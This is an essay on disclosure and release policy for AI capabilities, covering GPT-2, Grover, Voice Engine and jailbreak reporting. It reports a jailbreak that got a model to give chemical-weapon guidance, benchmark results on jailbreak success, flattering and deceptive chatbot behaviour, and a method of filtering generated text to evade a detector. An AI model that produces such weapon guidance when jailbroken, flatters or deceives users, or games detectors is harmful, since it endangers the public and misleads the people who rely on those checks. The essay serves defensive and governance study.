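A person who finds a software flaw knows about a problem in someone else's product. Dan Kaminsky, for example, could describe the DNS flaw but not repair it. With GPT-2, OpenAI was both the finder and the vendor. It had built the model, identified the danger and controlled the copies, and it alone decided when to publish.

Withholding GPT-2 was safer in one respect than withholding the details of a software flaw. The model could not hurt anyone outside the laboratory while OpenAI kept it private, whereas every unpatched name server remained open to attack by anyone else who found the flaw Kaminsky was keeping quiet about. OpenAI's protection lasted only until someone else built a similar model, and the announcement made that easier. Howard observed that the hard part of a technology is usually showing that it can be done. OpenAI had shown that and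 had published most of its method, much as Kaminsky's 2008 announcement led other researchers to guess at the flaw.

Publishing GPT-2 was riskier than publishing a software flaw that has already been patched. Attackers gain little from a published flaw against people who have installed the patch. Publishing GPT-2 released the capability itself, and there was no patch people could install to protect themselves from its misuse. OpenAI also could not recall the model if it had misjudged the risk.

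Keeping the product private also depends on nobody leaking it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by the OpenAI report's lead author, Solaiman, gives an example. In 2022 Stability AI began to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by letting people use it on the company's own computers. The model's weights leaked 12 days later.

The combination of roles also removed any outside deadline. No partner who held GPT-2 was free to publish it, so nobody could set a date for OpenAI. Nor could anyone make OpenAI wait longer if it chose to release too soon. Only people who rebuilt the model could force OpenAI to release it, and they could do so only by releasing the kind of model OpenAI was worried about.

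The EFF doubted that any research organisation could objectively judge the ethical and political effects of its own work. Crootof asked whether the research team, its institution, an independent board or a government should decide on release, and suggested that different harms might call for different bodies. OpenAI was still making the decision itself in November 2019.

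## Grover and Voice Engine: when the weak point is human trust

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected in 2019 that nobody could patch the public's tendency to believe a plausible article. The same difficulty arises with other models that imitate people, and developers have responded in opposite ways. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built Grover, a fake news generator, and released it so that others could build detectors. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which copies a person's voice from a short recording. OpenAI kept the model from the public and advised banks to stop accepting voices as proof of identity.

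### A generator that detects its own writing

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover to study machine-written disinformation before anyone spread it on a large scale (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). Unlike GPT-2, Grover works with the parts of a news article: the website, date, authors, headline and body. The user fills in some parts and the model writes the rest. Given a headline about a link between vaccines and autism and the name of a newspaper, it writes an article in that newspaper's style. It can then invent an author and improve the headline. The team trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news from about 5,000 websites. Its three sizes match the smallest, second-smallest and largest versions of GPT-2.

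The team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate articles for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 3. Articles from propaganda websites averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. Genuine news still scored higher than Grover's imitations of it. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. That is largely a question of style, so the scores do not measure how many raters believed the articles.

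To test detection, the team adapted Grover, GPT-2 and BERT to label articles as human-written or machine-written. BERT is a Google model designed for analysing text. The team trained each detector on 5,000 articles from one generator and 5,000 human-written ones, then tested it on 8,000 new articles, where random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Detector | Accuracy on Grover 124M | Accuracy on Grover 355M | Accuracy on Grover 1.5B |
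|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| Grover, 355 million | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| Grover, 124 million | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| BERT, 340 million | 93.7% | 78.9% | 68.0% |

Zellers and colleagues report 92 percent accuracy for Grover as a detector, against 73 percent for the best existing detectors. Much of that gap comes from size, because Grover had 1.5 billion parameters and none of its rivals had more than 355 million. When both models had 355 million parameters, Grover beat GPT-2 by about nine percentage points on the largest generator's articles. The team also built its detector from a slightly earlier copy of the generator, which few real defenders would have. Still, the detector identified GPT-2's news articles with 96 percent accuracy after training only on Grover's.

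The table also shows why the team wanted to publish its largest model. A Grover detector was right more than 98 percent of the time when it was larger than the generator, but less than 81 percent when it was smaller. Defenders who can get only a small model will therefore miss much of what a large one writes.

The detector succeeds because the generator cannot avoid leaving traces. A language model picks each word partly at random. If it may pick any word, it sometimes picks a very unlikely one, and the text drifts further from human writing as the article goes on. The usual remedy is to allow only the most probable words, such as those that together account for 96 percent of the probability. But people sometimes use improbable words. If each word in a human article has a 96 percent chance of being in the allowed set, the chance that all 500 words of an article are in it is 0.96^500, or about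 one in 700 million. A long article with no improbable words is therefore almost certainly machine-written. A copy of the generator is best at detecting such articles because it assigns the same probabilities to words.

However, an attacker can exploit a public detector. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that the Grover team also ran the model's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed. The remaining articles were harder for the detector to catch unless it had first trained on many of them, which Shevlane and Dafoe compare to a vaccine. They count this result as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Somewhat reassuringly, the team's main paper reports that a similar method, generating many texts and selecting among them, did not work well on very long passages. Still, the 92 percent figure applies to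 an attacker who does not check articles against the detector before posting them.

### The argument from computer security

In June 2019, the Grover team published the code and the smaller models, and sent the largest model to researchers who applied. It released that model publicly in September, after other groups had released large models. Rowan Zellers, first author of the Grover paper, wrote in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient, that more than 30 research teams had applied for and received the largest model.

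Zellers thought Grover could do little damage yet, because it wrote worse than people do and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to direct it. The largest version had cost only about $35,000, so a serious attacker could train something stronger. Researchers needed the model itself, and he expected that a restricted website where they could only submit queries would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of their work.

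The low cost supports release less well than Zellers suggests. Facebook can find $35,000 if a propagandist can, so the companies best placed to filter fake news did not need the team's copy. Release did help university researchers and small websites, for whom the cost could be an obstacle. Zellers was also dissatisfied with his own procedure, because checking each applicant took time and the team had written the rules alone. He wanted the research community to agree on common rules, and suggested that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether its authors should release the trained model.

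Salesforce, a business software company, made the comparison with computer security explicit when it released CTRL later that year. CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest GPT-2, and Salesforce described it as the largest language model yet released to the public. Users steer it with more than 50 "control codes", such as "Reviews" or "Horror", which set the style and subject. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, had first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he published CTRL, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that they were a reason for openness. In Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, he wrote that researchers, like those in information security, need access to the tools to expose and guard against malicious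 uses.

CTRL might help defenders because it can estimate which part of its training data best explains a given text. But Salesforce warned that this estimate does not measure truth, and it is also fragile. In Salesforce's own example, the best match for "Global warming is a lie" was a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but adding a full stop changed the match to a forum for unpopular opinions. Salesforce also consulted outside advisers before the release, including the non-profit Partnership on AI.

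### What publication gives each side

Socher's argument depends on whether knowledge of an attack helps defenders more than attackers. In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a model for answering this question. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise it, Swire contrasted open-source software with military defences. Openness tends to help defenders of widely used software, because its flaws are hard to keep secret and publishing them prompts programmers to fix the code. An army gains little from telling outsiders where its land mines are, because outsiders can teach it little in return.

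Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, extended this kind of reasoning to AI research. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. A publication could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worthwhile overall.

They first ask whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. Publication does little for attackers who could make the discovery themselves or learn it from one another, or for defenders who already know of the danger. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the publication identifies one, but redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

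Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe set this consideration aside and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each group can excuse itself by pointing to the next. Their approach is a sensible way to choose a common rule, but it is less useful to a developer whose rivals have already ignored the rule, as OpenAI's had by November 2019.

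The effect of a publication also depends on whether people can use what they learn. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others require money, equipment or years of training. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a piece of research but not to produce it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the Goldilocks zone. The form of the publication determines who is in it. A new insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, working code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the computing. Knowledge may also transfer from one use to the other, as the filtering experiment with Grover's detector showed.

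The value of publication to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution and whether one exists. A superficial change may fix some weaknesses, but others are part of the system's basic design, and some attacks can overwhelm any defence. Even a good solution may be too difficult to spread. A website's owner can correct its code for every visitor at once, but other solutions require millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits.

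### Software, locks and viruses

Almost all of these points favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can distribute it easily. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, because this is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. This account is somewhat optimistic, as the DNS case showed, but it explains why publishing flaws after a short delay usually makes software safer.

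In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out the master key to a building's mechanical locks from any one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that the only simple and fully effective countermeasure was to give up master keys. Owners all over the world would have to replace their locks by hand and lose a convenient system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the quarrel to a clash of professional cultures, in which Blaze followed a custom that works when flaws are easy to patch, while the locksmiths were used to a product that is expensive to change.

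Research on pathogens can be riskier still. Knowing how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders if it leads to a vaccine or treatment in reasonable time, but for some viruses it may not. HIV, for example, still had no vaccine after decades of work. Publication would then show attackers how to make the virus while doing very little to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe's extreme example is nuclear engineering, where knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

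They consider much of AI research closer to locks than to software. AI systems can take a person's place in conversations, sales or banking, and misuse then often exploits a useful social habit. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that habit.

Warning the public is an imperfect remedy, since people who learn to doubt false messages may also doubt true ones. Detecting cloned voices on the telephone would also require monitoring private calls, paying for a lot of computing and accepting some false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

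They support this claim with examples but do not measure how often it holds. It is most convincing for habits spread across a whole population. An institution can decide to change a habit built into its own procedures, such as a bank's telephone security check.

### The best case for openness

The security profession has a stronger argument for openness than Socher's early claim that language models were harmless. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote of military ciphers that a system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces how this principle spread from ciphers to computer security in general. Security professionals disparagingly call the opposite practice, protecting a system by hiding how it works, "security by obscurity".

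Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy because the flaws remain, as Schneier had argued, and defenders may feel safe when they are not. They also value openness because it lets many people look for weaknesses. They add that people cannot meaningfully opt out of some technologies, such as banking, and so need reasons to trust them that do not depend on their own expertise.

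This reasoning applies to tools that imitate people. A bank that identifies customers by voice is secure only while criminals lack a good way to copy voices. If one developer keeps its voice-copying tool private, the bank's system remains just as weak, and the bank may wrongly conclude that it has time to fix the problem. If any customer could copy their own voice and try it on their own account, the bank would find the weakness much harder to deny.

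Kerckhoffs's principle concerns how to design a system, though, and people who still depend on a badly designed one are not safer when criminals get better tools. Users of a good cipher keep only a key secret, and they can change it if somebody steals it. A voice makes a poor key because its owner reveals it in every conversation and cannot replace it. The principle is a strong argument for abandoning voice identification, and a weaker one for releasing a voice-cloning tool before banks stop using it.

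### Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model needs a 15-second recording and its transcript to copy a new voice. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles that speaker reading a new text. OpenAI does not have to train the model further for each speaker.

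OpenAI first used Voice Engine only with voices it had chosen. From September 2023 it powered the spoken replies in ChatGPT, and from November a service that reads text aloud in six preset voices, all based on professional actors. Late that year, OpenAI began letting a small group of partners copy other voices. Doctors at one partner, a Rhode Island health system, used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from the audio of a video she had recorded for a school project.

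On 29 March 2024 OpenAI publicly described these tests and said it would not release the model widely for now. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the partners had to obtain each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create voices of their own. OpenAI watermarked the audio to trace its origin and monitored how partners used the model. Before any wide release, it wanted a way to verify that the speaker had knowingly agreed, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. It also urged society to prepare, starting by phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts.

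OpenAI separated the warning from the tool more cleanly with Voice Engine than it had with GPT-2, which researchers needed for building detectors. Without access to Voice Engine, banks could still learn that voices had become easy to copy. Kaminsky had also warned administrators while withholding the details of the DNS flaw, but he had a patch ready and a date for his talk. OpenAI had neither, and did not say when or whether it would release the model.

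By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, there is a clear case for keeping a tool like Voice Engine private, because a person with no technical skill could use it and victims have no easy defence. The case is weaker on counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers could get the capability anyway. When OpenAI announced the preview, Fortune (2024) reported that several start-ups already sold voice copying and that some of their products were open to the public. One of them, ElevenLabs, had launched a test version about a year before investors valued it at $1.1 billion in January 2024, according to Entrepreneur. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls with an artificial copy of President Biden's voice just before the state's primary.

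OpenAI's restraint thus kept one more tool from criminals, possibly a better or cheaper one, but they already had others. Because those tools were available, the warning was hardly news by March 2024. OpenAI's private demonstrations to senior policymakers, which began in the summer of 2023, were probably more useful, although some rival products were on sale by then.

### Whether the banks acted

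Banks had begun offering voice identification to wealthy clients more than a decade earlier, typically by asking them to say a set phrase over the phone. This should be among the easier social habits to change, because each bank controls its own system and can require another form of proof without persuading the public to stop trusting familiar voices.

On 22 July 2025, almost 16 months after OpenAI's advice, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that some financial institutions were apparently still accepting voiceprints. He called this "a crazy thing to still be doing" and said AI had fully defeated the method, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top financial regulator, replied that they might think about partnering on new verification methods.

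Altman named no bank and gave no figures. His remark suggests that the change was incomplete, but it doesn't show how many institutions had made it by then or had never used voiceprints. His company also had an interest in being seen to have given good advice. Still, Bowman's reply indicates that the regulator had no timetable of its own to offer.

OpenAI's advice also lacked the pressure of a disclosure deadline. OpenAI addressed a whole industry and offered customers no test of whether their own bank was at risk. Each bank could weigh the cost of changing its procedures against a fraud that might never happen to it.

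Altman also told the conference that some "bad actor" would release a tool for this kind of fraud, and that making one was not very difficult, as Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'* reports. If so, a developer that withheld its own tool could delay this kind of fraud only for a limited time, and how the banks used that time mattered more than its exact length.

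### From a closed preview to a consent check

BGR noted that Voice Engine was still unreleased more than a year after its announcement. OpenAI has since offered voice copying to selected businesses as Custom Voices. It announced broader access in December 2025, but Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice* that the company still limited the service to eligible customers for safety reasons. Businesses still had to request access through the sales department as late as September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

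Under OpenAI's current rules, the speaker must record a fixed sentence of consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample to be copied. Each organisation may create up to 20 voices this way. Any developer who uses OpenAI's API can also create a voice from a written description, without a recording, but may not ask for an imitation of a named person. None of these announcements mentions Voice Engine, so a newer model may now do the copying. *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026) reported that OpenAI told developers in October 2026 that it was retiring its older "tts" speech models. These models probably powered the 2023 reading service, which ran on Voice Engine.

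Other large companies now sell voice cloning with a similar check. Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models, released in September 2026, copy a voice from 30 seconds of audio once the speaker has consented, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI asked for such a check in 2024, and it should stop a casual user from copying the voice of a colleague or relative.

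OpenAI's version, however, accepts a matching voice as evidence that the right person has agreed, which is close to what OpenAI told banks to stop doing. Somebody could in principle fake the consent recording with another company's voice-copying tool. Screening customers is a separate obstacle to this, but it doesn't protect a person who answers the phone and hears a familiar voice made with a different product.

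## Jailbreak reports: flaws found in models already in use

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak does so across a wide range of harmful requests. Outsiders find many jailbreaks by testing publicly available chatbots. The developer usually runs such a model on its own computers, so it can change the model after release. Unlike with GPT-2 or Voice Engine, an outsider has a flaw to report and a vendor can act on the report.

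Developers do not always act on jailbreak reports. In October 2025 the safety researcher Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, by emailing the address the company gives for such problems. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). His co-author, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

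### What a fix can mean for a model

A developer has three main ways to respond to a jailbreak. The first is to retrain the model on examples of requests it should refuse. This changes the model itself, but it takes time, and the new version may also refuse harmless requests that resemble the examples. The second is to add a filter, a separate program that checks users' messages or the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Engineers can update a filter quickly, but the model itself stays the same. The third is to ban the accounts of people who misuse the model, which leaves the weakness in place and stops those people only until they open new accounts.

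A flaw in ordinary software is often one mistake in the code, and correcting it stops every attack that relied on it. A language model learns what to refuse from examples, so there is no single line of code to correct, and people can express the same request in endless ways. If a developer blocks only the exact text a finder reported, a different wording may still get the same answer.

This makes it harder to decide how much to tell the developer. In their 2002 draft standard, Christey and Wysopal asked finders to send the vendor all known details. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which took effect in August 2026, allows the non-profit evaluator to hold back some of its attack inputs so that it can check later whether a repair has fixed the wider problem. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, takes a similar view. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple,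 Yucel and colleagues (2026) recommend telling developers in general terms how their safeguards failed but withholding the test inputs, because a developer could make its model pass those tests without making it more robust.

Google and its critics disagree about whether developers can fix jailbreaks quickly. Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right solution, because it believes a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that with some methods a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A developer that fixed so many jailbreaks one report at a time would make little progress, so their case depends on the methods that block whole classes.

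The MLCommons benchmark gives some idea of how well models resist public jailbreak techniques. The team put 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then in forms altered using eleven such techniques. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent. The average rise was about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models and roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, or they may have misunderstood the altered requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The program that judged the answers also tended to label safe ones as unsafe. The results suggest that some developers have learned to make their models resist well-known techniques, but they do not cover commercial chatbots, which often have additional filters.

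One jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Developers train on much of the same text and teach their models to refuse in similar ways, so the models can share a weakness even though the companies share no code. Cloud companies may also offer the same model through their own services. A finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, the same problem that led vendors to release their fixes for the 2008 DNS flaw together.

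### Two categories of flaw

Transluce's policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws, and it does not require every fault in a model to be reported privately. Most of the problems Transluce studies are behavioural flaws.

| | Security vulnerability | Behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious people could soon exploit for real harm, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix | Most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards, such as flattery, deception or harm to users' mental health |
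| Notice to the developer | Generally before publication | Decided case by case |
| Time limit | Generally 60 days if the system is public, or longer by agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort | None |
| Notice to others | Other developers and hosting platforms, if the flaw may affect them | Hosting platforms, decided case by case |

Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak that makes a public chatbot help with cyberattacks. It would normally tell the developer, could warn other companies whose models might share the weakness, and would publish within about two months. Now suppose it finds that the chatbot flatters distressed users and agrees with their false beliefs. This information would be very useful to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child but of little use to criminals, and the developer may need years of research to fix the problem. Transluce decides whether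 to give advance notice by considering whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. For the flattery problem, all three could favour publishing at once.

This is a sensible way to adapt the software practice, because private notice is useful only if the vendor can act on it. But the definition doesn't work well for the most dangerous cases. Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of security vulnerabilities, yet its definition requires a feasible fix, which Google doubts exists. Strictly, a severe jailbreak with no known fix would count as a behavioural flaw, like flattery, and would have no deadline. Transluce could then withhold it under an exception for information that would do more harm than good. The policy applies this exception especially to open-weight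 models and other systems that nobody can feasibly repair.

Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that offers researchers no legal protection or has a record of retaliating against them, which gives developers a reason to treat researchers well. Transluce sometimes signs non-disclosure agreements to get privileged access to a system, and these can override the policy. In those cases, it promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.

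Transluce wrote the policy to meet Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Under this requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Neither standard is law. HackerOne, which sells disclosure services, expects the European one to influence regulators and buyers.

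### Where a finder can send a report

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both ran bug bounty programmes that paid for jailbreaks eliciting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers had to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic's barred participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent.

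Unlike the waiting period in coordinated disclosure, this silence lasts until the company agrees to end it. The agreements also leave unclear whether a finder may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing too early could help someone cause serious harm, but argue that agreements this broad protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

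Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their security programmes. Google told users to report bad answers through the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a "thumbs-down" button and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them describe the method behind a jailbreak or came with any assurance that someone would act.

A finder also takes a legal risk, because testing whether a model will produce dangerous material usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company's security programme excludes them. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), the disclose.io project reviewed ten American state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for people who use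 AI in security research. The bills regulate developers, but disclose.io expects them to discourage researchers as well.

Fear of lawsuits may affect the companies too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer might prefer to leave a report unanswered because a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue it. They offer this as one possible reason and have no direct evidence that any company stayed silent because of it. An understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

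A company that does respond to a report decides for itself how serious the flaw is, often by criteria it has not published. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and has contacts at many of them, but he reports that developers still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee any action. The two authors have an interest in better reporting channels, since they find jailbreaks themselves and would gain credit and possibly money. But much of their argument relies on the companies' own published terms.

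Barton-Cooper and Gleave's best evidence that developers can do better comes from Anthropic. In 2026 the US government reportedly suspended access to the company's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak involving cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of this kind in the model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, and reports about weapons still go through the closed bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference in treatment to outside pressure, since a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon is no less serious than one that helps a hacker.

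They want every developer to take four steps:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Publish the criteria for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, instead of for a month or two about a particular product.
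- Share data on jailbreaks and remedies with other developers.

For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent body modelled on CERT/CC. It would check each report, notify every affected company and the relevant government agencies at once, and allow a limited time for repairs. Afterwards the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how often each company's models fail and how long it takes to fix them, which would put pressure on slow companies without revealing any jailbreaks. But it would hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need very good security.

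In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool gives people a place to send reports, but developers can still choose not to respond.

### How much of a finding to publish

Maple and colleagues had to decide what to publish about the eight models in their benchmark. Readers cannot trust a benchmark's comparisons without evidence, but the evidence included hundreds of working attacks. All eight models had open weights, so no developer could repair the copies already in circulation.

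They recommend judging each release by how severe the weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, whether someone could exploit it at scale, whether it is fixable, and what further consequences it might have. They also ask whether a publication only records that a weakness exists or makes it much easier to exploit. Because nobody can take back published results, they treated every decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm, not the typical one.

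MLCommons published each model's overall grade, its scoring rules and the measured error rates of its automated judge. It published results for each type of harm and each broad type of attack only as averages across all eight models. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the names of the specific techniques, but authorised reviewers can see the full records. One member organisation has already used this access to examine the attacks, but readers without it have to trust the reviewers.

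MLCommons expects never to publish results on weapons capable of mass casualties in more detail than the average across models, because specialised knowledge is the main thing attackers lack. For child sexual exploitation, child safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can state a margin of error, but its current judge is not yet accurate enough for that.

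### What assessors can see, publish and compel

Most of the outside testers that AI companies call "third-party" are, strictly speaking, second-party assessors. The difference matters because testers with more access tend to have less freedom to publish.

| Assessor | Can see | Can publish | Can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party (the developer's staff) | Potentially everything, including unreleased models and the design of the safeguards | What the employer allows | Nothing, unless the employer gives them authority over releases |
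| Second-party (outsiders working by agreement) | What the agreement grants, sometimes including models without safeguards | What the developer's review leaves in | Nothing, though some may reveal that the developer removed material |
| Third-party (independent outsiders) | What any customer can see, or the whole model if its weights are open | Anything lawful, unless they sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing directly, but they can set a date and publish |

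Second-party assessors can learn things that outsiders cannot. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some of them access to early models, models with fewer safeguards, and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A tester who compares a model with and without its safeguards can tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to use it.

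In return, OpenAI controls much of what outside assessors publish. A 2025 contract clause that the company released requires assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. The clause states no limit on the grounds for refusal, whereas OpenAI's 2019 agreement with GPT-2 partners let it refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI says it reviews work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A clause from another agreement lifts confidentiality from non-commercial research on versions already open to the public. In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the developer time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

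The following month, Anthropic went further on access by announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they cannot know with the closed bounty programmes.

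In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for stronger terms. They want evaluators to have editorial control, direct contact with a company's board, and protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome. Companies could still redact some material, including intellectual property, but only for a limited time. Anthropic's stated reason might well have qualified, so the main gain for readers would have been eventual access to the evidence.

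AEF-1 is meant to ensure that evaluators are independent, but it has gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that it covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or hope to. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, and the correct answer on the AEF-1 checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. He also argues that the standard cannot address evaluators' fear of losing future access. OpenAI says that payment never depends on an assessor's results, but this does not remove that fear.

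None of these arrangements lets an assessor order a developer to fix a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators with good access may achieve little if their findings don't influence the developer's decisions. A law could change this, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. An audit requirement would not by itself oblige a company to fix what the auditor found.

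Independent finders have the most freedom, but a publication deadline gives them less power over an AI developer than over a software company. Publishing a jailbreak when the deadline passes could help people build weapons, and the developer knows that a responsible finder will hesitate to do it.

### Deadlines for flaws that nobody can fix

One reason to keep a deadline even for a flaw described as unfixable is that the finder often has only the developer's word for it. If this claim were enough to suspend publication, every developer would have a motive to make it. Google and its critics already disagree about whether jailbreaks in general are quick to fix. People who know about a flaw can also protect themselves without a repair. A hospital can choose another model, a business can stop its chatbot from handling certain tasks, and a government can ask why the product is still on sale. Meanwhile,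 attackers may find the same flaw, and probably will if simple public techniques are enough.

The argument against a deadline for disclosing jailbreaks is that deadlines work by speeding up a repair, and no repair is available. Attackers can use a working jailbreak as soon as it is published, while most users have nothing to install. Even Schneier made an exception for critical systems that nobody could easily repair. CERT/CC had a 45-day rule in 2000, but its *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat any such period as the start of a negotiation.

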